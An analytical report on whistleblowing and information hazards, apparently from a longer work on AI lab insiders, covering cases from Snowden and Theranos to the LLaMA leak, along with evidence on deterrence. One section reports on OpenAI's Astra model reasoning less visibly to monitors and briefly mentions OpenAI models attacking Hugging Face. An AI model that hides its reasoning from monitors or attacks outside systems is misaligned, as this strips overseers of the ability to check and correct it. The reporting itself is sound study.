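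The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reached different conclusions about two of the programmes Edward Snowden exposed. In January 2014 it called for an end to the phone-records programme, having found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to an investigation. Six months later it judged that PRISM, which collects foreigners' messages from American internet companies, was valuable and, at its core, lawful.

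Snowden says he raised his concerns with more than ten officials. The NSA found only one relevant email, a question about which laws took precedence, and the House intelligence committee rejected his account. Still, he had reason to distrust official channels. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, had complained internally and to Congress about an earlier programme before he talked to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010 and dropped the serious charges a year later.

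The strongest objection to Snowden is how much he took. The House committee reported in 2016 that he had removed 1.5 million documents, most of them about military and intelligence work rather than anyone's privacy. Reading that many at a minute each would take one person about 12 years of full-time work, so he cannot have checked them as Ellsberg checked the Pentagon Papers. Snowden says he relied on the journalists to choose what to publish, which was more careful than the way WikiLeaks published American diplomatic cables unredacted in 2011. But he also gave a Hong Kong newspaper details of American hacking in China, which is the sort of spying the NSA exists to do.

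The Verizon order was only a few pages long, and Snowden could have released it without the rest. Suppose disclosing the order was worth +10 to the public and disclosing the unrelated secrets was worth −15. The leak as a whole would then have done net harm, even though the part people remember did a great deal of good. The unilateralist's curse is a much stronger objection to leaking the unrelated secrets than to leaking the order, because thousands of NSA staff had access to secrets of that kind and good reasons to keep them.

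Nobody outside the government can check the size of that harm. The Defense Intelligence Agency predicted a grave impact on national defence, but the public version of its assessment blacks out nearly all the details. Officials also had to assume that foreign governments might obtain everything Snowden had copied. Griswold's change of mind is a reason to discount such predictions, but a limited one, because the Pentagon Papers were a history that ended in 1968, while many of Snowden's documents described methods still in use.

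### Theranos

Theranos, a company founded by Elizabeth Holmes, claimed to run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung joined it after university and found that its machines, called Edisons, often failed quality checks. Shultz found that in one set of runs the machines detected syphilis in only about 65% of infected samples, while the company claimed 95%.

Shultz and Cheung both went to management first. In 2014 Shultz sent Holmes his analysis, and her deputy, Sunny Balwani, replied by insulting his grasp of statistics. Shultz's grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, sat on the company's board and sided with Holmes. Cheung took her doubts to Balwani, who questioned her qualifications. Shultz and Cheung resigned that spring.

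Shultz had also written to New York's health regulator under a false name, and in 2015 he talked to John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal*. That September Cheung wrote to the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories. Its inspectors arrived within weeks, and in January 2016 the agency declared that the laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy. Theranos then voided two years of Edison results. In 2022 juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of fraud, though Holmes's jury acquitted her of the charges involving patients.

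Cheung and Shultz had compared notes at work. Neither published a company secret that would have helped a competitor, and each left the decision to someone who could check their claims. If Cheung had been wrong, the inspectors would have found a working laboratory. The company's lawyers still pursued both of them, and Shultz's parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal costs.

### Facebook and Twitter

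Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research before she left in May 2021. She gave them to the SEC, Congress and the *Wall Street Journal*. According to one slide, Facebook's Instagram app made body image problems worse for one in three of the teenage girls who already had them. Facebook pointed out that on 11 of the 12 problems in the study, more of the girls who struggled said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The documents were authentic, but surveys of how users feel cannot show what Instagram caused. Haugen's conclusion that the company put profit ahead of safety was her interpretation.

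Frances Haugen made no formal internal complaint at Facebook, although she says she had watched colleagues raise the same problems without result. Much of what she took consisted of warnings that Facebook's researchers had written for their managers, so she had better evidence of her colleagues' views than their silence would have given her. Her lawyers removed the names of users and junior staff from the copies for Congress. Still, the documents covered subjects from teenage users to human trafficking, and a narrower collection would have supported her main claim. Weeks after she testified in October 2021, a group of state attorneys general opened an investigation into Instagram, and in 2023 dozens of states sued its owner, by then renamed Meta.

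Peiter Zatko's case is the least settled. Twitter hired Zatko, a well-known hacker, to run its security after attackers took over the accounts of Barack Obama and Joe Biden in 2020. It dismissed him in January 2022, citing poor performance, during a dispute over whether executives had misled the board about security. That July he sent a long complaint to the SEC, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice. He alleged that about half of Twitter's staff had access to sensitive systems and that the company had broken a promise to the FTC to protect users' data. Twitter called the complaint inaccurate and inconsistent.

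He had therefore raised his concerns inside the company before going to officials with the power to investigate. Copies of his complaint also went to Congress, and a congressional aide passed one to the *Washington Post*, which published it in August. Some of the complaint was plausible on other evidence, such as a jury's conviction that month of a former Twitter employee for acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Regulators never published findings that would settle most of his other claims. Elon Musk, who was trying to get out of buying Twitter, emphasized Zatko's allegations about fake accounts, which had the least evidence behind them, but he eventually bought the company.

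The table compares the six disclosures, including how many others could have made them.

| Disclosure | Who else knew | Main claims | Internal or official routes first | More than needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellsberg | About 35 other analysts, mostly in part | True | Yes, senators and the White House | Little; he withheld the negotiations |
| Boisjoly | Fellow engineers and managers | True | Yes, and only those until the accident | No |
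| Snowden | Many officials, some judges and legislators | True | Disputed | Yes, far more |
| Cheung and Shultz | Other laboratory staff | True | Yes | No |
| Haugen | Many employees | Documents true, interpretation disputed | No formal complaint | Somewhat |
| Zatko | Executives and engineers | Partly supported, mostly unsettled | Yes | Little |

### Thirty whistleblowers

Six cases chosen for their fame cannot show what usually happens. Beri and Baker tried to be more systematic by drawing 30 names at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers. One list is by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers, and the other is on Wikipedia. They kept only cases from 1970 onwards and spent 90 minutes to three hours on each, using press interviews and other published sources.

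At least 26 of the 30 (87%) had a moral motive, and the evidence on the other four was unclear. Many also had other motives, as at least a third held a grudge and about a quarter had a financial incentive. Journalists may prefer sympathetic sources, and whistleblowers have good reason to describe themselves as principled, which could inflate the share with moral motives. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case, and argue that it doesn't explain the result. But the unilateralist's curse applies even when everyone has good motives.

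Between 57% and 67% of the 30 whistleblowers faced retaliation. The figure is a range because three cases had too little information to tell. Employers unjustly dismissed at least six people, and at least four received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of roughly half and helped those of at least five.

Half of the 30 first reported to someone outside the organisation, and at least 25 made their last report outside, so at least ten started inside and later went outside. Boisjoly wrote that research had found that all whistleblowers first try their own chain of command and that organisations punish all of them for going outside. Beri and Baker's figures contradict both claims, since 15 began outside and at least ten escaped retaliation.

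### What fame leaves out

Beri and Baker's sample has the same weakness as AIWI's six cases. They acknowledge that it includes only people whose reports succeeded and that it favours famous cases. An employee whose manager fixes the problem after one email is unlikely to appear on any list, so the sample may exaggerate how often people go outside their organisation. Dramatic retaliation is more newsworthy, which probably raises the retaliation rate. Beri and Baker suspect that the share who sought anonymity, 13%, is too low for the same reason.

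The same filter makes disclosures look more accurate than they are. Suppose a true disclosure has a 5% chance of becoming famous, and a false one a 0.25% chance because it usually fizzles out. If half of all disclosures are true, 95% of the famous ones will be true. If only a fifth are true, 83% of the famous ones still will be. The accuracy of famous disclosures is therefore only weak evidence of how accurate disclosures are in general. Mistaken disclosures do sometimes become famous, as Blake Lemoine's claim that a chatbot was sentient did, but his was an unusually entertaining story.

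Disasters also affect which cases become known. People know about Boisjoly's warning because the shuttle exploded. Engineers who objected to launches that went well left no comparable record, and neither did insiders who considered a disclosure, asked a colleague and learned that they had misunderstood something. Estimating how often a lone dissenter is right would require those cases as well.

But a few cases are enough to disprove a rule that dissenters should always give way. Cheung and Shultz would have been wrong to defer to their managers, or to read their colleagues' silence as a sign that the tests worked. In all six cases, the silence of others was weak evidence that nothing was wrong, because nearly all of them would have risked their jobs by speaking up, and some would have risked prison. The Challenger engineers did defer, and their case shows that deferring can lead to deaths.

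We can also learn more from these cases about method than about frequency. Ellsberg and Cheung asked others to judge their evidence and disclosed only what their claims required, so both can be defended without appealing to how things turned out. Snowden's best defence is the court rulings, which vindicate his release of one order addressed to a telephone company but do not justify his decision, made alone, to take a vast number of unrelated files.

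## Disclosures that spread dangerous knowledge

Some of the files that Edward Snowden copied could have helped foreign governments evade or imitate American spying, whether or not the NSA had broken the law. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The definition does not cover false accusations, though they can also do harm.

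Bostrom describes several forms the hazard can take. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, may be dangerous. So may a general idea, because a skilled developer can work out the details and sometimes needs only to know that something is possible. Even drawing attention to a published fact can help someone who wants to do harm, because they have countless methods to choose from and don't know which will work.

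### What a lab does and what it knows

An insider at a lab needs to distinguish information about the lab's conduct from capability information, which would help others build or misuse a powerful model. Conduct includes skipping a safety test or sending a regulator a misleading report. Capability information includes model weights, training methods and instructions for getting round a safeguard.

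Disclosing a fact about a lab's conduct can be temporarily dangerous. An employee who announced the gap in Anthropic's biological-weapon filters during its third month would have alerted any malicious contractor to it. Software researchers who find a security flaw customarily handle this problem by telling the maker privately and publishing once the flaw is fixed or a deadline, often 90 days, has passed.

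The unilateralist's curse is strongest for capability information. One person who posts model weights online decides for everyone, because nobody can recall the copies. Many people also tend to know such secrets, since hundreds of engineers may need a training method for their work.

Suppose a disclosure would do ten times as much harm as in the earlier examples, and people's estimates of its value are ten times as uncertain because they have to guess what strangers will do with it. Each person still misjudges it 15.9% of the time, and if 25 people act on their own judgement, there is still a 98.7% chance that at least one releases it. The expected harm is therefore ten times as large.

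### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the American government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, from explaining how the hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, had pieced the design together from public sources. The magazine refused the government's offer to rewrite the article without the restricted data, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. Judge Robert Warren then made a last-minute plea for voluntary censorship, which also failed, according to *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*. He issued an injunction on 28 March.

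Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, accepted that the magazine's article on the hydrogen bomb was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building one takes a large industry and a team of scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid fruitless approaches and get the weapon sooner. Only five countries had it by then, 26 years after the first American test. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, argued that the article would prove that secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security. Warren replied that people could debate nuclear policy without knowing how to build the bomb.

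His main argument was what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the article, he would damage press freedom, which a later court could repair. If he wrongly allowed it, he could help cause a nuclear war. By the break-even formula, if wrongly publishing would do 1,000 times as much harm as wrongly suppressing, a 0.1% chance that the article is dangerous is enough to justify suppression. But as with an insider's forecast of catastrophe, one has to multiply the harm by the chance that the article would make the difference. If that chance is one in 1,000, the break-even point rises to 50%.

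Experts disagreed about how much difference the article would make. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on American nuclear weapons, swore that its central concepts were not in the public literature. Other experts, in an affidavit quoted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, thought that many competent scientists could probably derive them from public documents. Warren concluded that "many wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals can hold diametrically opposite opinions." The unilateralist model predicts that someone will publish when experts disagree like this.

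Joe Manning, a reporter at the *Milwaukee Sentinel*, wrote an article on thermonuclear weapons after a week of research in public libraries. Knoll said in an MPR broadcast (1979) that the court order barred him from saying whether Manning's article was correct. A researcher also found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the government's weapons laboratory. Warren kept the injunction in place. Charles Hansen, a programmer who collected documents about nuclear weapons, then described the design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. A paper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped the case the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November (MTSU, *United States v. Progressive Inc*).

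Hansen wrote his letter to protest the government's handling of the case, so the government helped provoke the disclosure it wanted to prevent. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Nobody has shown that any country used Morland's article to build a bomb, partly because many other people could have written it. When more people are able to disclose a secret, disclosure becomes more likely, but each of them does less harm by going first. If there was a 50% chance each year that somebody else would publish, Morland brought the disclosure forward by about two years. Warren thought even a short delay could be critical with weapons of mass destruction, and he may have been right. An insider should still be wary of the excuse that somebody else would have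 done it. Everyone who knows a secret can use it, and if they all do, they will release secrets that would otherwise have lasted for decades.

The magazine also disclosed more than its argument required. The basic secret took up only eleven lines of the manuscript, according to the affidavits. Knoll and Morland could have cut those lines and made the same point, because once the lawsuit was filed, few people could doubt that a journalist without a clearance had found something the government wanted to hide.

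### The unredacted cables

The diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks released in 2011 were dangerous for a different reason: they named people who had talked to American diplomats in confidence. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, had given WikiLeaks about 250,000 cables. Starting in November 2010, a group of newspapers had published selections with the names of people at risk removed.

The full archive got out through a series of mistakes. Julian Assange, who ran WikiLeaks, gave a *Guardian* journalist the password to an encrypted copy. The book the journalist published on WikiLeaks in February 2011 included the password, which he said he had understood to be temporary. By then copies of the encrypted file were circulating online. In late August a German newspaper reported that the file and its password were public, and a few days later WikiLeaks published everything without redactions.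 It argued that hostile governments could already read the cables, so the people named in them deserved to know. Its former newspaper partners condemned the decision.

None of these people set out to expose the diplomats' sources, and none of them caused the exposure alone. If each person who holds a copy has an independent 5% chance of losing control of it, the chance that at least one does is 23% with five holders and 64% with twenty. Manning gave away the whole archive with the names still in it, so the sources' safety depended on everyone who handled it later. Ellsberg, by contrast, withheld the volumes on peace negotiations from the newspapers.

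The leaks did some known harm, though less than officials feared. An Ethiopian journalist fled his country after police questioned him about a cable that named him. American prosecutors later said that some people named in leaked documents had disappeared, but could not prove that the leaks were the cause. When Assange pleaded guilty in 2024, the judge noted that the government had identified no personal victim.

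### Meta's model weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but by then thousands of people could have had copies, and programmers soon got the smaller versions running on laptops.

One person defeated Meta's policy by leaking the models, and nobody could undo the leak. Two American senators wrote to Meta in June about the risk that criminals would use the models for fraud, malware and harassment. Some misuse probably followed, but nobody has traced a major disaster to the leak. That July Meta released a better model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, so the leak brought open access forward by about five months, for a model that was weak by later standards.

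The leaker, who was never publicly identified, alleged no wrongdoing, so the leak was not whistleblowing. The person may not have been an insider, since Meta had given the weights to outsiders. Leaking the weights of one of the unreleased models that worried Axios's sources in 2026 would be much more serious.

### The Astra report

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* is harder to judge because it disclosed both a safety concern and a commercial secret. It came out on 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and reported that a technique improving the model's performance would also make the model reveal less of its "thinking". In general terms, the technique passes a model's intermediate work through the same parts of the network more than once before the model writes its next word.

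Kahn (2026) explains in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses* that the method can make a model cheaper to run, which matters to businesses that complain about the cost of the best models. But it also moves some of the reasoning out of the text that people and monitoring software read. Investigators had relied on that text to work out what happened when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines. Several other experts worried less about Astra itself than about rival labs taking the method further.

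Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had a similar worry but blamed the journalists. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* recounts that within hours he wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a much older model. Two of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed a month later made similar statements. Pachocki was in effect claiming an information hazard, since rivals who think a leading lab has adopted a risky method may hurry to copy it.

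The idea was already public. Raschka, who writes about how language models are built, traces it to a 2018 paper and describes an openly released model that used it in July 2026. He thought it highly likely that Astra used the method, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. Learning that a leading lab uses a known idea can still help a rival considerably. Raschka also describes experiments with a version of the technique in which the smallest models did better without it and larger ones often did better with it, so a company that had tested it only on small models might have given up on it.

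The report may also have blamed the wrong cause. Raschka argues that the method does not by itself stop a model from writing out its reasoning, and that making a model larger could also have that effect. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, reports that OpenAI disputed the story but acknowledged that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, and said this was unintentional. So the public had reason for concern even if the method was not responsible.

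A source could have raised that concern by reporting how much less Astra wrote down, which would have told rivals very little. But outsiders needed to know roughly what the technique was to ask one question. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asked whether OpenAI could easily increase the amount of hidden computation later. An evaluator or a regulator could have asked this in private.

### Hazard as an excuse

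Labs have an incentive to describe embarrassing facts as dangerous, and Bostrom's broad definition of an information hazard makes this easy. His list includes hazards to a company's intellectual property and hazards of embarrassment. He also points out that information about a criminal's whereabouts is a hazard to the criminal, though it may be good for the police to have it. A lab could therefore correctly call a leaked email an information hazard without giving the public any reason to want it kept secret.

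Institutions have used secrecy this way. Warren distinguished his case from the Pentagon Papers partly because, in his reading, the government had shown in 1971 only that publication might embarrass the United States. OpenAI's ban on mentioning its exit agreements protected no dangerous knowledge. Pachocki's reply about Astra is weaker evidence. He published a figure for the model's depth within hours, so it was probably not too dangerous to publish earlier. But companies keep technical details private out of habit and competition as well as embarrassment, and he promised to share more later.

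Staff could also abuse whistleblowing. Transformer reports that executives fear employees will release trade secrets "under the guise of whistleblowing", and the Astra report shows that a disclosure raising a genuine concern can also contain a real secret.

To test a claim that information is too dangerous to disclose, it helps to ask what a competent stranger could do with it that he could not do before. Bommasani and colleagues list areas where the public lacks information about labs, including data acquisition, safety and security practices, and testing before release. A lab could describe most of this without helping anyone build a model, although details of a security weakness could help a thief. A lab that publishes its scores on dangerous-capability tests when they are reassuring cannot plausibly say that a worrying score is too hazardous to publish.

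### Sharing less, or with fewer people

Suppose an insider knows that a model gave testers real help with a dangerous pathogen, and that the lab told a regulator the model had passed. She can sort what she knows by how useful it would be to a stranger.

| What she knows | What a stranger could do with it | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|
| The lab misreported the test | Nothing harmful | The regulator, and the public if the regulator fails to act |
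| The score and the lab's own limit | Learn that the model may be worth misusing | The regulator, and the public once the safeguards work |
| The testers' questions and the model's answers | Possibly copy the method | Only officials with secure facilities |
| The model's weights | Run the model without safeguards | Nobody; officials can test it at the lab |

Redaction works best when the person disclosing a document redacts it before anyone else has a copy. It can fail when readers can fill the gaps from other sources. In the *Progressive* case, the government argued that public facts could become dangerous when combined. A redactor therefore has to consider what a document would reveal to an expert who has read everything else, and it may take an expert to judge that.

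Disclosing that a result exists without its method has a longer history in biology. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers and take outside advice. Bostrom and colleagues think this may have helped lift the unilateralist's curse. In late 2011 an American advisory board went further and recommended that two journals withhold the full methods when publishing studies of bird flu that could spread between mammals. It reversed its advice a few months later for revised versions of the studies. One difficulty was that officials had no good way to give the missing details to the scientists who needed them. Announcing the results had also revealed that such a virus was possible, which is a hazard in itself.

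An insider can avoid much of this by taking the sensitive part to a body with secure facilities. If officials do nothing, she can still publish that the lab misreported its test. American law gives some immunity for confidential disclosures of trade secrets to officials, and the European Union launched a tool for secure reports about AI in late 2025. But encryption protects a report only in transit, so the insider should ask who will read it and where they will keep it. Each new reader adds to the 5% risks that made the cables unsafe. Accepting secrecy can also silence a person. Morland and his editors refused security clearances because the required agreements would have restricted what they could write, so they could not attend the closed hearing in their own case.

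### Whether lab whistleblowers have done this kind of harm

No whistleblower at an AI lab is publicly known to have helped a rival, a criminal or a foreign government build or misuse a model. Saunders, Balaji and the twelve former OpenAI employees revealed little or nothing that could have done so. Jones came closer, since he had found a way around an image generator's filters, but he reported it to Microsoft first. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the three allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation, which is not a competitor.

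The known losses of capability information came from other sorts of people. Someone with access to LLaMA posted it online without stating any concern about Meta's conduct. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of the French lab Mistral leaked one of the lab's models, and Mistral's chief executive attributed the leak to over-enthusiasm. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. The Astra report is the hardest to classify because nobody has said publicly who the source was or whether they meant to warn anyone.

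The lack of known harm does not prove that the risk is small. A rival that learned something useful from a disclosure would have no reason to announce it. There have also been few cases. Even if none of the 22 insiders whose concerns AIWI has documented caused this kind of harm, a true rate as high as one in eight would still produce that result about one time in 20.

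## Why institutions protect whistleblowers, and whether it deters misconduct

A government or company that protects whistleblowers accepts that some disclosures will be false and that a few may do harm. In return, it hopes that outsiders will learn about wrongdoing they would otherwise never have heard of, and that managers who fear exposure will behave better.

### Who pays for a disclosure

If an employee reveals that her company has overcharged a million customers by $10 each, the public gains $10 million, but she gains $10 at most and she alone may lose her job. Economists expect people to do too little of anything that hurts them a lot and mostly benefits others. Here the result is underdisclosure, meaning insiders make fewer disclosures than would be good for the public.

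Employees who expose misconduct often suffer for it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009). Of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said the company had dismissed them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the employee did not give a name.

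Protection can reduce the harm whistleblowers face, but Bigus and Momsen (2023) point out in *Whistleblowing*, a review of the law and economics, that it gives nobody a positive reason to speak. For that, an insider needs a strong conscience or a reward. Healthcare fraud often cheats the government, and whistleblowers can then claim a share of the money it recovers. Among the frauds Dyck and colleagues studied, employees exposed 41% in healthcare and 14% in other industries. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for other differences between industries.

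"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" found no sign that the protection Congress gave corporate whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect. But its data ended in 2004, so employees had little time to learn about the law or come to trust it. A later finding that workers complain more when unemployment benefits rise suggests that the cost of retaliation affects whether they speak up.

Rewards and protection have side effects too. An insider whose reward grows with the damage may wait for the damage to grow. Someone about to lose a job for poor work may file a weak complaint to gain legal protection. Bigus and Momsen cite a study of 770 reports made to outsiders about financial misconduct at listed American companies. Investigators substantiated 237 of the reports, or 31%. Bigus and Momsen also describe a model in which a manager who can prove that an executive manipulated the accounts accepts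 a bonus to stay quiet. A lab that offers severance pay in return for a non-disparagement agreement makes a similar exchange openly, whether or not it has anything to hide.

### How the threat of exposure works

The second benefit is deterrence, which can work even if no one speaks up. Suppose misconduct would bring a company a gain G, the chance of exposure is p, and exposure would cost the company L in fines, lost customers and so on. Misconduct pays only if G is greater than p × L. *The Deterrence Effect of Whistleblowing* (Johannesen and Stolper, 2017) takes this reasoning from the economist Gary Becker, who applied it to crime in 1968.

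If misconduct gains a company $10 million and the penalty is $50 million, it pays as long as the chance of exposure is below 20%. With 25 insiders who each have an independent 1% chance of disclosing it, the chance of exposure is 22%, just enough to deter. If fear halves each insider's chance, the total falls to 12% and misconduct pays again. The same formula produces the unilateralist's curse, because a company with many insiders has trouble keeping any secret, whether or not it conceals misconduct.

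The simple version leaves out false alarms. An honest company may also be penalized if its insiders misread the evidence. If this happened to honest companies as often as to dishonest ones, the threat of a penalty would give them no reason to be honest. The deterrent is the extra risk that misconduct brings. If q is the chance of suffering the same penalty without having done anything wrong, a company gains from misconduct when G is greater than (p − q) × L.

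In the earlier example with 25 insiders, suppose the good disclosure (+1) is about a lab that has misbehaved and the harmful one (−1) is about a lab that has not. If the penalty is $50 million in either case, the threat can outweigh the following gains.

| How insiders behave | Exposure if the lab misbehaves | Exposure if it does not | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
| All act on their own judgement | almost 100% | 98.7% | $0.7 million |
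| One in ten of those in favour dares to act | 88.9% | 33.0% | $28 million |
| One in fifty of those in favour dares to act | 34.6% | 7.6% | $13 million |
| All act, but a regulator then decides | 84.1% | 15.7% | $34 million |

If all 25 speak whenever they think it right, the threat deters almost no misconduct, because the lab faces exposure whether or not it behaves well. The curse undermines deterrence as well as causing harmful disclosures. The threat is strongest when insiders can speak freely to someone who checks their claims before any penalty follows. The table exaggerates the problem, since a lab that has done nothing wrong can often clear its name and would then lose less than $50 million. Even so, leaking something embarrassing but innocent does not help keep labs honest.

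### Evidence from corporate fraud

Dyck and colleagues studied how corporate frauds came to light, which bears on the chance of exposure. They started from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, discarded small companies and weak cases, and read about 800 news articles on each of the remaining 216 to find out who first exposed the alleged fraud. Employees exposed 17% of them, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. The employees' share may be too low, because some journalists could have had tips from insiders who never came forward. The frauds remain alleged because all the cases settled.

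Share prices also fell by about 20% on average in the two days around exposure. Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) found in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* that when whistleblowers were involved, companies paid larger penalties and guilty executives went to prison for longer. That may be partly because people are more willing to report the worst frauds.

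Those two studies concern misconduct that had already happened. To find out whether whistleblowing changes later behaviour, Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, compared 317 listed firms named in retaliation complaints to OSHA between 2003 and 2010 with similar firms that employees had not accused. After the complaint, the accused firms misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively than the others, and the difference lasted at least two years.

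According to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*, the accused firms had been much more likely to misreport before anyone complained. This suggests that the complaints often targeted the right firms, but it also makes the decrease in misconduct harder to interpret. Companies caught at an unusually bad moment tend to improve afterwards whether or not anyone reports them, and comparing them with similar firms only partly corrects for this. Even if whistleblowing caused the whole decrease, that would show that accused companies become more careful, not that other companies do.

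Berger and Lee, two accounting professors, tested the broader effect. The SEC's reward programme began in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act and covered all listed American companies at once, so there was no obvious comparison group. But Berger and Lee noticed that some companies were already exposed to similar state programmes. Several states paid whistleblowers who exposed fraud against the state, which could include fraud at companies whose shares the state pension fund held. The federal programme made less difference to those companies.

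A study of the accounts of more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014 found that the estimated probability of fraud fell by 12% to 22% at newly exposed companies relative to the others. The state laws had reduced it by 11.5%, and by more where the rewards were more generous. Using the midpoint of 17% and two rough estimates of how common and costly fraud is, the study calculates that the programme keeps about 1.9% of large listed companies from committing fraud. It would also save shareholders about 0.29% of the companies' market value a year, or $29 million for a company worth $10 billion.

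Nobody can observe undetected fraud, so Berger and Lee used a score that estimates the risk of misstatement from a company's published accounts. Chicago Booth's *Do whistleblowing laws work?* explains that the score uses measures of accrual quality, business performance and outside financing. A company could lower its score by becoming more honest or by producing accounts that look more ordinary. Berger and Lee found no significant effect on audit fees, but did not try to count the programme's other costs.

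Johannesen and Stolper had a more direct measure, because people who feared exposure moved their money. Heinrich Kieber, a computer technician at LGT Bank in Liechtenstein, had copied customer files and later sold them to German intelligence for about €4.2 million. The public found out in February 2008, when police raided the home of a prominent German executive. It was the first leak from a bank in a tax haven that Johannesen and Stolper knew of. In the quarter of the raid, deposits that foreign households and firms held in tax havens fell by more than 10% relative to deposits in other international banking centres. Deposits between banks did not fall in the same way, which makes the financial crisis a less likely explanation.

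They also looked at the shares of 46 listed Swiss banks that are known to have helped customers evade tax. Within four days, the shares lost 2.2% more than market movements would predict. For banks that American prosecutors later investigated, the figure was 6.1%. Swiss banks with no known link to tax evasion had no unusual losses, so investors seem to have expected the illegal business in particular to become less profitable.

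Johannesen and Stolper then studied 12 later leaks and disclosures, including the Panama Papers. Deposits responded much less, and Max Planck Society's *The deterrence effect of whistleblowing* (2022) reports that share prices did not respond significantly. Their explanation is that the first leak had taught evaders that leaks could happen, so they had already allowed for the risk. The results would also fit if the most easily frightened customers had left in 2008. The deposit figures also cannot show whether those customers started paying tax or just moved their money into other assets.

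Companies may also behave better when staff report problems internally. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) used NAVEX's records of nearly two million reports from over 1,000 listed companies, and found that companies with more reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits. Stubben and Welch's earlier CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), estimated that a company one standard deviation above average in hotline use had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over three years and paid 20.4% less to settle them.

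This is evidence against the common view that a busy hotline means a badly run company. It does not prove that hotlines prevent lawsuits, since a well-run company may both encourage reports and give people less reason to sue. Most of the reports were also about matters like harassment and discrimination, and only 0.7% concerned accounting.

There is also some evidence against a strong deterrent effect. In at least 67% of Beri and Baker's 30 famous cases, somebody had blown the whistle on the same organisation before, and in at least 53% somebody did so again later. The typical organisation had tens of thousands of employees, so the later wrongdoing may have had nothing to do with the earlier kind, but the first exposure had not prevented a second.

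### What it costs to live with possible leaks

A company can respond to the threat of exposure by behaving better or by becoming harder to expose. OpenAI has restricted some projects to staff with specific permission, a practice known as "tenting", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). Some people close to the company said this made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. If each insider has a 1% chance of speaking, as assumed earlier, cutting the number who know about a problem from 25 to five lowers the chance of exposure from 22% to 5%.

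Fewer people would also be able to leak something dangerous, which is a benefit. But colleagues without access to a project cannot catch its mistakes, and an insider who doubts a test result has fewer people to ask.

Labs have also begun to watch their staff more closely. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, when an article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the company's security team feeds the text into a version of ChatGPT that can search staff emails and Slack messages. The tool identifies files and channels that contain the information and shows who had access to them. It is unclear whether it has caught anyone. It would work as well on someone who exposed a failed safety test as on someone who leaked a launch date, and colleagues who had only opened the same file would fall under suspicion.

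OpenAI and Anthropic are both recruiting more people to investigate insiders. According to Revelio Labs employment data cited in Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), Anthropic had recruited for 33 such posts by November 2026, up from 14 in all of 2025, and OpenAI for 22, up from nine. Security specialists also recommend checking employees' finances and social lives, and even giving them lie-detector tests. They complain that about 90% of companies ignore the risk that a spy might compromise an executive, so the scrutiny falls mostly on people with less power to do harm.

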